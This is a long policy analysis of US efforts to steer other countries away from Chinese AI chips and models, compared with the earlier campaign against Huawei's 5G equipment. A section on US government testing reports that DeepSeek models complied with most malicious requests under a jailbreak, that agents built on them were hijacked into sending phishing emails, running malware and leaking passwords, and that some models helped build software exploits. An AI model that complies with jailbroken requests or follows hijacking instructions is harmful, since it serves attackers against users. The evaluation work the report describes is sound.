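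Beijing also accused Washington of undermining trade talks the two governments had just held in Geneva. On 21 May its commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who enforced the American restrictions on Huawei's chips, according to *Tensions flare between the US and China over Huawei’s AI chips*, which cites Bloomberg. A multinational operating in both countries could then risk an American penalty for using Ascend chips and a Chinese lawsuit for refusing them. Fortune (2025) asked whether buyers would now have to choose between Nvidia and Huawei. Most buyers abroad had no such choice in practice, since nearly all Ascend chips seemed to be in China.

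The guidance covers chips, boards and servers but does not mention the models trained on them. That gap could matter soon, because DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and is aiming for 2027, according to Business Standard. A foreign ministry that ran V5 on Nvidia hardware would not be using a Huawei chip itself.

### Malaysia's eight chips

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS issued the guidance, Malaysia appeared to ignore it. Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, said Malaysia would be the first country to activate a type of Ascend server "at national scale". She promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026 and said DeepSeek would make a model available. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here".

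Malaysia's sovereign AI stack consisted of only one server with eight Ascend chips, run by the Malaysian company Skyvast, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs*. Skyvast and a Chinese partner, Leadyo, said they planned to deploy 3,000 advanced GPUs by 2026. Even that would have been less than a tenth of the number of Nvidia chips that Washington cleared G42 to buy six months after the stack's launch.

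Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reported that Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the next day without giving a reason. Huawei said that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. Huawei's statement and the account of the launch could both be true if Skyvast got its server from a reseller. On 21 May the trade ministry, MITI, said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

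The timing suggests American pressure. Malaysia was facing a 24 per cent tariff, Oracle was planning huge data centres there with Nvidia chips, and Trump's officials were drafting new chip controls that would cover the country. But MITI said that a project of this importance would need legal and operational checks, so Teo may instead have announced a private venture as national policy before anyone had done them. The government withdrew its name from the project but did not ban Huawei.

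### What American diplomats tell other governments

Downloaded models are harder to find than Huawei servers, so Washington has tried a different approach with models. On 24 April 2026, the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise concerns about Chinese models distilled from American ones. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Washington also sent a separate protest to Beijing.

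The cable made three claims about these models:

- Chinese companies had obtained American capabilities through secret and unauthorised distillation.
- The resulting models seemed to match the originals on selected tests but did not have their full performance.
- The companies had deliberately removed safeguards, along with mechanisms that kept the original models politically neutral and truthful.

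The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless and an attack on China's AI industry, Newsmax reported. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. It had previously said that its V3 model learned from material gathered on the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI. That statement does not rule out accidental use, since the web contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote.

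The cable was also meant to prepare for possible "follow-up and outreach" by the US government. A foreign official could reasonably take that as a hint that Washington might one day penalise these companies, and that their customers should plan for it. Humain still introduced its Arabic model from MiniMax a little over four months after the cable.

### The evidence on distillation

Most of the public evidence for copying comes from the American companies that say they were copied. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of "industrial-scale" campaigns against its Claude models. It estimated that the three had created more than 24,000 fake accounts and held over 16 million exchanges with Claude, including more than 3.4 million by Moonshot, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi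 K3*. In April Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began sharing information about such attempts.

These figures are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot check the account logs, and all three companies would benefit if customers came to distrust cheaper Chinese rivals. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much they improved any Chinese model.

The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model to date, and it came close to the best American models on several benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He said the company had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Moonshot denied the allegations (Liu, 2026, *What is China’s Kimi K3 and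 why is the US so rattled*).

Users had already noticed that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, found through statistical analysis that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, though that text could have come from either the open web or a distillation campaign.

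*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several researchers objected that the White House had offered too little evidence. The dates are the biggest problem for Kratsios's account, because Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable*. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind the download figures in *The ATOM Report*, argued that distillation mostly passes on a model's style. He said the most advanced skills come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Doing this through a competitor's paid service would be too slow and expensive.

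Moonshot probably distilled earlier Claude models to some extent. The two-week gap makes it very unlikely that Fable explains K3's strength, though Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers at the end of training. It is debatable whether this counts as theft. Elon Musk has testified that his company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok and that the practice is common in the industry. Kratsios accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but objects to doing it secretly and on an industrial scale.

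### How the US government tests Chinese models

The cable's claims about performance and safeguards are easier to check, because anyone can download the models. Most of the official tests come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. The table gives the main capability results for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped evaluate Kimi K3.

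| Chinese models | Published | American models in the comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model led on almost all of 19 benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, still behind in software and cyber tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the leading American models |
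| Kimi K3 (cyber skills only) | July 2026 | The strongest American cyber models | Completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 |

The test of DeepSeek V4 best supports the claim about performance. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found much larger gaps on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 solved 46 per cent of a partly secret set of abstract puzzles, compared with 63 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 79 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models were almost equal in mathematics.

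CAISI combined the results into one scale, on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 more than 90 per cent. This gap matters much more to a company that wants an AI agent to rewrite its software than to a ministry that wants to summarise letters.

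Washington's case against Chinese models has become harder to make on price. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the spring of 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. The tests also don't show that distillation caused the gap in performance, since a laboratory with fewer chips might well fall eight months behind without copying anyone.

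DeepSeek did worse on safeguards. In 2025 the most secure of its three models complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8 per cent. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords.

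However, weak safeguards are not evidence for the cable's claim that someone "deliberately" stripped them. A developer in a hurry may spend less effort teaching a model to refuse. Safeguards also vary among Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and that it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused when testers gave it ten practical tasks in building software exploits. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 also helped with such work.

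Political bias depends heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking sensitive questions in Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The figure was 7 per cent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The bias should concern Chinese speakers in Singapore or Malaysia more than officials in Peru or Egypt.

CAISI's comparisons have several limitations. For the GLM-5.2 report, it ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that the developers might add to their online services, and compared their safeguards with those of American products that had their filters on. CAISI acknowledges that testing the developers' own services could have given different results. The comparison is fair for a government that plans to host a model itself, but less so for someone who uses the developer's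 chatbot. When CAISI measured cyber skills, it switched the American filters off, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

CAISI is also in an awkward position because it belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports. To its credit, it chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results, and it published findings that favoured DeepSeek. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was less careful when he said that the 2025 report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", since American AI is also foreign in most countries.

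### The argument over a ban at home

American officials have considered much tougher measures at home. In 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which cites Axios. The White House discussed an order making American companies legally responsible for the security of any Chinese model they hosted. Advisers who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped these plans.

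The Chinese model Kimi K3 revived proposals to restrict Chinese AI companies. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration could impose sanctions on Chinese companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Senior officials also debated a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that both open and closed models have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment.

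Both camps had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with free ones, whereas Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever made it. *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion piece in Semafor, also objects to a ban on practical grounds. It calls enforcement futile and recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can download powerful models without safeguards.

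Officials have since looked for ways to make Chinese models unattractive without banning them. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, they are using procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies, an approach that a person close to the government described to Axios as "slower and more durable" than a ban. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted that officials would create enough legal risk to deter regulated companies, but probably not so much that the big cloud providers would stop offering Chinese models, because start-ups would then move to less reputable hosts.

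In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. Two congressional committee chairmen had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, whose Cursor coding tool includes a model based on Kimi. Airbnb's chief executive had earlier described heavy use of Qwen, but the company now told Reuters that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that American providers hosted the few Chinese ones. Publicity alone may therefore have some effect, at least on what companies say.

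For partner governments, the debate makes Chinese models more a legal risk than a forbidden product. A bank in Jakarta that needs access to dollars might avoid Qwen in case Washington later imposes sanctions on Alibaba, while a start-up there might not care. A ban on hosting could backfire by pushing foreign customers from American infrastructure to Chinese. If Amazon had to stop running Chinese models, a Brazilian developer who used Qwen on Amazon's servers could move to Alibaba's cloud.

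Many Western and some Asian governments have banned officials from using DeepSeek, but they cited data privacy rather than distillation. The US government's own use of a Chinese model makes it awkward for American diplomats to ask them to go further. In September Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

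## Do the deals and threats work?

American deals and threats have persuaded many governments to sign documents and helped keep Huawei hardware out of some rich countries and companies. There is much less evidence that they have reduced the use of Chinese AI. Developers abroad adopted more Chinese models while the pressure grew. The closest precedent is Washington's campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment, which has lasted long enough for researchers to compare dozens of countries.

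### Three meanings of success

Washington could claim success if a government signs an American text, if that country stops using Chinese AI, or if China's share of the AI market abroad falls, but any one of these can happen without the others.

A country's signature on an agreement is poor evidence of which technology it uses or whom it works with. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration and joined WAICO three weeks later. Saudi Arabia never signed, but its company Humain promised to avoid Huawei equipment. Humain still offers customers a Chinese model, so a company can give up Chinese equipment without giup Chinese models.

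China's share can also rise while some countries do what Washington wants. Suppose ten national markets are the same size and a Chinese company has 30 per cent of each. Two governments ban it, so it cuts its prices and raises its share of the other eight markets to 40 per cent. Washington has the two bans it wanted, but the company's total share has risen from 30 to 32 per cent. China's share may also fall without any government changing its policy, for example if Chinese factories cannot make enough chips.

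Even a real change may not result from American pressure. A company that never planned to buy Huawei servers gives up nothing by promising not to buy them.

### The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment

In 2012 the US House intelligence committee called Huawei a national security threat and advised American companies not to do business with it. In May 2019 President Trump signed an order that effectively shut Huawei out of American 5G networks. American officials then toured the world asking other governments to keep it out too, arguing that Beijing could use Huawei to spy on its customers or gain control over their networks. Rühlig (2025) writes in *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited* that independent evaluators had found security flaws that Huawei was slow to fix, but that there was no proof that China had exploited them or that Huawei had deliberately built in back doors.

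Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned that in the worst cases countries that used Huawei could lose American intelligence sharing and diplomatic and military ties. Richard Grenell, the ambassador in Berlin, threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Germany. Germany did not ban Huawei, and the United States did not carry out the threat. In August 2020 the United States added the "Clean Network" programme, which was meant to protect data from authoritarian governments. The United States also signed 5G security agreements with several countries.

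China also made threats. In 2019 its ambassador to Germany said that excluding Huawei would have consequences, apparently referring to the German carmakers that depend on Chinese customers.

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) makes the broadest comparison. It uses news reports to classify the positions that 70 countries with large or medium-sized economies held in October 2021.

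| Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The government has banned it | 6 | Australia, Japan, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| The government restricts it, or major operators have chosen other suppliers | 23 | Germany, India, Malaysia, Vietnam |
| The government leaves the door open | 23 | Brazil, South Korea, Turkey |
| Networks use it without apparent restrictions | 18 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Philippines, United Arab Emirates |

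More than two years after Trump's order, 41 of the 70 countries were using Huawei freely or were open to doing so. At least four of the 18 in the bottom row have since joined Pax Silica: Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar and the UAE. Their membership is a new success for American diplomacy, but it does not show what equipment their mobile networks use.

### Soldiers mattered more than trade

Christie and colleagues then tested which characteristics of a country predicted that it would reject Huawei. The strongest predictor was the number of American troops there. In their model, the chance that a country used Huawei without restrictions fell from 44 per cent with the fewest troops to 5 per cent with the most, while the chance that it banned Huawei rose from 2 to 25 per cent. Countries that bought more of their weapons from the United States were also more likely to reject Huawei. A formal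 alliance or partnership had a weaker effect, cutting the chance of unrestricted use from 41 to 20 per cent.

Trade with the United States made no detectable difference to whether countries accepted Huawei. Countries that got a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more likely to accept it, but the other measures of trade with China had no clear effect. This is discouraging for an American strategy that now relies heavily on tariffs, but the researchers measured how much each country traded with the United States, not whether Washington had threatened to restrict that trade. They also finished coding their data years before the "reciprocal" tariffs of 2025.

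The link between hosting American troops and rejecting Huawei does not prove that American pressure worked. A government that fears China may both welcome American soldiers and distrust Huawei, and might have rejected the company even without a visit from Pompeo. The researchers also tested security ties, national power and trade in separate models, so their estimate for troops does not account for a country's wealth. South Korea hosts a large American force and still did not rule Huawei out.

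The classification probably overstates how many countries complied. A country could be placed in the second row of the table because its telephone companies had bought from Ericsson or Nokia, even if their reasons were commercial. Germany is in that row even though Rühlig found that the Chinese share of its radio access network, the antennas and related equipment that connect phones, had not declined. He expected the share to stay at about 60 per cent until at least 2028.

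### The cost of replacing what is already there

Governments found it easier to ban Huawei when they had little of its equipment. Chatham House's *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (2019) noted that American and Australian infrastructure had been largely free of Huawei since 2012, whereas Britain had been using its equipment since 2005. Operators usually build 5G on top of their older networks, so removing Huawei could mean replacing working 4G equipment too. Chatham House warned that this would be very expensive for Britain and risk years of delay.

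In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, but gave operators until 2027 to do it. The Huawei equipment already installed there affected the timetable more than the decision. In Germany it seems to have affected both. Deutsche Telekom, a major Huawei customer, responded to the threat of American sanctions by protecting its supply instead of giving up Huawei. It signed a contract to stockpile Huawei components that relied on American technology licences.

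The role of price is harder to measure. Huawei reportedly received as much as $75 billion in Chinese state support over 25 years, and Chinese state banks lent about $30 billion to its customers, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Rühlig. Cheap credit should matter most in poorer countries. Christie and colleagues found that smaller economies were more likely to accept Huawei, but suggested this was because larger economies can better withstand Chinese retaliation. They did not include price or existing equipment in their models, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

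### Europe agreed on a policy and then divided

European Union (EU) countries agreed on common 5G guidance but followed it to very different degrees. All member states worked on a non-binding "5G toolbox", published in January 2020, which recommended limits on high-risk suppliers and discouraged reliance on a single company. Sweden banned Chinese technology from critical parts of its 5G networks. Italy imposed so much paperwork on operators using non-European suppliers that Huawei became less and less economical. France licensed equipment for only three to eight years, which gave operators a reason to avoid suppliers that might lose approval. Hungary stayed open to Huawei. Germany waited until July 2024 to make an agreement with its three mobile operators, which Rühlig considers largely symbolic.

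In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a compulsory version. Mobile operators would have to remove key components from high-risk suppliers within 36 months after a list of those suppliers is published, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026). The proposal covers 18 sectors, including cloud services and semiconductors, so it could eventually also affect Chinese AI infrastructure.

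Member states have since weakened the EU's draft law. They asked for a more flexible deadline for removing risky suppliers, which would take account of the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites Reuters. They have also dropped a plan to let the Commission designate whole countries as cyber risks, though the EU would still be able to ban individual suppliers. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Politico report that member states feared economic retaliation from Beijing. If Politico is right, China's threats changed the draft law when Washington had already been pressing Europe for about seven years.

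### Huawei's share of the market

The research firm Dell'Oro estimates that Huawei's share of worldwide telecom equipment revenue has risen by about three percentage points since the American campaign began, according to RCR Wireless News' *Telecom equipment market rebounds*. That figure includes China, where American diplomats had no chance of shutting Huawei out. Outside China, Huawei still had the largest share in the first half of 2025, at 21 per cent, against 17 per cent for Nokia and 16 per cent for Ericsson, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*.

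Huawei also had the highest worldwide revenue in 2025 from radio equipment, a central concern in the 5G dispute. But TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* reports that the research firm Omdia ranked Ericsson first and Huawei second outside China. Huawei was first in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa, third in Europe, and outside the top three in North America.

Stefan Pongratz of Dell'Oro says the market open to Huawei has undoubtedly shrunk, but the company has done remarkably well in what remains. Huawei might have sold far more without the campaign. Still, its European rivals no longer count on taking its business. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, told analysts that replacing high-risk vendors in Europe was "not an opportunity" at present, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei*. The campaign probably reduced Huawei's sales in rich allied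 countries but not its share of the world market.

### Where AI differs from 5G

A country has only a few mobile operators. They need government licences, sign large contracts with their suppliers and put up antennas that inspectors can see. A government that decides to ban Huawei therefore knows which companies it has to deal with.

Open-weight models have no such bottleneck. Anyone can download DeepSeek or Qwen without signing a contract, and a government may never find out. A government can keep Chinese models out of its ministries, but it would struggle to stop a small software company from building a product on one. Even for 5G, IEEE ComSoc's *Strand Consult* (2022) reported that the consultancy of that name had found little transparency about how much Chinese equipment was in European networks. Copies of a downloaded model would be far harder to count than network equipment.

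Pressure may mainly make companies less willing to admit what they use. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares scientific papers with American patents. Researchers at American companies engage with Chinese models in their papers, but the patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although they often mention American models. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and political caution keep the Chinese names out. Patents might also cover different kinds of work, so the gap does not prove concealment. Either way, if Washington judged its success by patents, it would underestimate how much American companies engage with Chinese models.

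Models are also much cheaper to replace than mobile networks. A developer can often switch from Qwen to an American model by changing some software and testing the results. That makes a ban easier to obey, but it also lets developers switch back easily when officials lose interest.

Existing equipment gives Washington an advantage in chips that it lacked in the 5G dispute. Huawei was already in many countries' mobile networks when that dispute began, whereas most AI data centres already run on Nvidia chips. Governments that refuse to replace expensive equipment therefore help the American supplier.

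The United States also has more to gain commercially from keeping out Chinese AI than it did from keeping out Huawei. A European government that dropped Huawei could buy from Nokia in Finland or Ericsson in Sweden, so American officials could present their request as a matter of security. They now ask governments to avoid Chinese AI and buy American AI, which makes it easier to suspect a commercial motive.

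The 5G precedent applies best where a Chinese company builds and maintains a data centre. Cronin and Lai extend it to AI services, arguing that Huawei's dominant position in Indonesia's 5G networks gives Beijing a base for selling them there. Huawei's existing contacts and contracts could help it win orders. But Indonesians can use any company's chatbot over a Huawei network, so dominance in 5G does not automatically lead to AI sales.

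### Chokepoints and the power to watch

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the best-known theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that as global networks grow, some parts attract far more connections than others, until much of the world's money or information passes through a few central points. A state with legal authority over those points can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after a prison design in which a guard can observe every cell. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

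Washington has tried to gain the power both to monitor who uses AI chips abroad and to cut off their supply. The planned monitoring of G42's data centres would let American officials look for forbidden users, and export licences already let them stop chip deliveries. Both powers depend on the small number of companies that design and make advanced chips.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which a state can exploit its position in a network for a "bargaining advantage" over others in a contained system. Such an advantage makes a government more likely to give in to Washington but doesn't guarantee it. AI is also only partly a contained system, because a country that depends on the United States for chips can still get models elsewhere.

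### When threats persuade

Economic threats work better when the target needs the relationship more than the country making the threat does. Christie and colleagues trace this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that a country can gain influence by making others need its trade more than it needs theirs. The less dependent country can end the relationship more easily, so the other has a reason to adjust its policies, sometimes before it is asked to. By this logic, Washington should have more power over a government that needs 100,000 chips than over one that needs a translation model.

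Unequal dependence makes a threat effective only if the weaker government believes that refusing will probably bring a penalty and that complying will probably prevent it. Suppose a country would lose 20 points from a threatened penalty and 6 from doing what Washington wants. Its government expects a 60 per cent chance of the penalty if it refuses and 10 per cent if it complies. Complying lowers the expected loss from the penalty from 12 points to 2. This saving of 10 points is greater than the 6 points lost by complying, so the government is better off doing what Washington wants.

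Now suppose Washington often penalises cooperative countries too, and the government puts its risk of being penalised after complying at 40 per cent. Compliance then lowers the expected loss only from 12 to 8. Because complying saves 4 but costs 6, the government should refuse.

Grenell's empty threat against Germany made refusal look safer. More recent American behaviour may make governments doubt that cooperation will protect them. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica but still needs new chip licences, and Japan kept to its trade deal but was listed alongside Malaysia for proposed tariffs.

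### Why smaller states keep their options open

Hedging can be sensible even for a government that prefers one side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which have some technological strength and room to manoeuvre between the United States and China. It identifies three strategies: delaying a commitment, siding with one power on selected matters only, and acting as a go-between when the powers disagree about rules.

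The case for delay is that nobody knows which technology or set of rules will prevail. A government that commits early may be stuck with an inferior system and with regulations that do not match those of its main customers. Tran argues that such mistakes can be hard to reverse. Staying out entirely is also difficult, because modern economies depend on trade, technology and finance from both the United States and China.

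Delaying a decision does not always preserve the choice, however. Canada put off its decision on Huawei for so long that its telecom operators reportedly excluded the company themselves, fearing that they would later have to tear out its equipment. The government formally moved to ban Huawei from 5G only in May 2022. American officials may hope that the legal uncertainty they create around Chinese AI models will likewise lead companies to avoid them before any ban.

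A government that hedges may not want Chinese technology. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios in June 2026 that his country sought "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners. IFP expects most countries to want American technology without depending on the United States. An American offer could attract such governments if it let them change suppliers later.

### A country that could join both sides

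An invented example shows how benefits and threats combine. A country can join an American-led AI group, a Chinese-led one, or both. American membership is worth 10 points and Chinese membership 6. If the country joins both, it loses 2 points to duplicated work and incompatible systems. Washington may also expel it for joining both, with probability p, which would leave it with only the 6 points from the Chinese group.

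| Choice | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| American group only | 10 |
| Chinese group only | 6 |
| Both, and Washington tolerates it | 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 |
| Both, and Washington expels it | 6 |

The expected value of joining both is 14(1 − p) + 6p, or 14 − 8p. This is more than 10 when p is below 0.5, so a government that thinks expulsion is less likely than not should join both, even though it values the American group much more than the Chinese one.

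Now suppose American supply becomes unreliable. Licences arrive late, or Washington suddenly withdraws a model, and membership is worth only 7. Joining both is then worth 11 − 5p, compared with 7 for the American group alone. The minimum probability of expulsion needed to deter the country rises to 80 per cent, because the country now has less to lose.

In general, the threshold is (C − k) / (A − k), where A is the value of American membership, C is the value of Chinese membership and k is the cost of overlap. Washington can discourage dual membership by making expulsion more likely or its own group more valuable. If American membership were worth 18, the threshold would fall to 0.25. Greater incompatibility between the two systems would also discourage dual membership, by raising the cost of overlap. If that cost rose from 2 to 6, the country would gain nothing by adding the Chinese group,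 even with no risk of expulsion.

The result depends on what the country loses if it is expelled. In the example, it loses only its membership in the American group. If it also lost chips that it needed for other projects, expulsion might leave it with 1 point instead of 6, and the original threshold would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31. But Washington supplies chips to some countries outside Pax Silica, so membership may be worth far less than 10.

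China can make threats too. If Beijing would punish a country for staying out of its group, joining only the American group might be worth 7, while joining both would still be worth 14 if Washington tolerated it. The threshold would then be 0.875.

Another simplification is that p is fixed. In practice, Washington decides whether to expel a member after it has joined the other side, and expulsion would hurt Washington too. A country with scarce minerals may reasonably think the threat is a bluff, which might help to explain Kazakhstan's choice. But if Washington expelled one small member, other governments would probably raise their estimate of p. The example also treats the government as a single person who cares only about the average outcome. A cautious prime minister might avoid a 30 per cent risk of losing American chips even if taking it gave a better average outcome, and the defence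 and trade ministries might disagree about what each membership is worth.

### Does pressure create its own competition?

Critics say American pressure pushes China to develop substitutes faster and leads other countries to demand digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology they rely on. Defenders of the pressure reply that China still has too few chips to replace American supply. The history of Huawei's phones supports both arguments.

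Huawei's share of the European phone market has fallen from around 20 per cent in the early 2020s to about 2 per cent. Rühlig links the fall to security concerns, but American restrictions had also cut Huawei off from parts of Google's Android ecosystem, and that loss probably mattered more to ordinary buyers. Huawei responded by developing an open operating system, OpenHarmony, which has made it less dependent on American software but has not won back its European customers.

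Jin and colleagues looked for a similar response in AI. They tracked "forks", copies of a software project that developers make to work on themselves. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 143 per 1,000 projects, compared with 12 for those associated with the United States. The difference was greatest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that use fewer or cheaper chips.

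This is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers responded to the restrictions, but not that the restrictions caused China's success with open models. Beijing was already encouraging open collaboration in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to release free models when few foreign customers knew their names. Language models were also improving quickly over the same period. Jin and colleagues describe an association rather than a proven cause.

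Chinese developers have kept improving their models. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that they had cut the American lead in frontier models from about nine months to four or five in little more than a year, according to Cronin and Lai. Yet Chinese laboratories also depended on American hardware. DeepSeek, the best-known example of Chinese success under pressure, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted for China to comply with earlier export controls.

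That dependence limits what China can sell abroad. A single foreign project equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia B300s could use up most or all of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Chinese companies also need those chips at home, so a government planning a national computing centre probably has no real Chinese alternative. IFP notes that China may still compete in countries with modest needs by bundling a small number of chips with other infrastructure. A hospital that needs one server, for example, may be able to buy a Chinese one.

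Demands for digital sovereignty grew louder after Washington restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The EU stressed the importance of sovereignty afterward, Axios reported. Soon after the restrictions, Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, dismissed the push for homegrown AI infrastructure as "backward and counterproductive".

But concerns about sovereignty can hurt Chinese suppliers too. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the January proposal to remove high-risk suppliers an important step towards European technological sovereignty. A government that worries about foreign control could reject both Huawei's servers and American cloud services. The main exception is Chinese open-weight models that it runs on its own computers.

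The backlash is therefore likely to affect models well before chips. Washington can threaten to withhold chips as long as China cannot supply enough of its own, but each interruption gives customers more reason to pay for an alternative. In the invented example, a Chinese offer worth 8 points instead of 6 would raise the threshold for joining both groups from 0.5 to 0.75, even if American supply remained perfectly reliable.

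## Has the contest blocked US–China talks on AI safety?

The contest has not stopped the talks. President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. China continued the talks even as the United States kept tightening its chip controls. But the talks have produced little that works. The incident channel was not operating in mid-November, and the main evidence for the leaders' promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is an American official's television interview.

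### The 2024 talks

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The dialogue helped prepare the way for a meeting between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024, which focused on military uses of AI.

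Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, says China showed little interest in negotiating in good faith about shared risks. According to his account in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), American technical experts focused on safety while their Chinese counterparts focused on export controls. McGuire speaks for only one side, but his account is the most direct evidence that the chip dispute has already spoiled a safety meeting.

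In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. But both included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

### Beijing, May 2026

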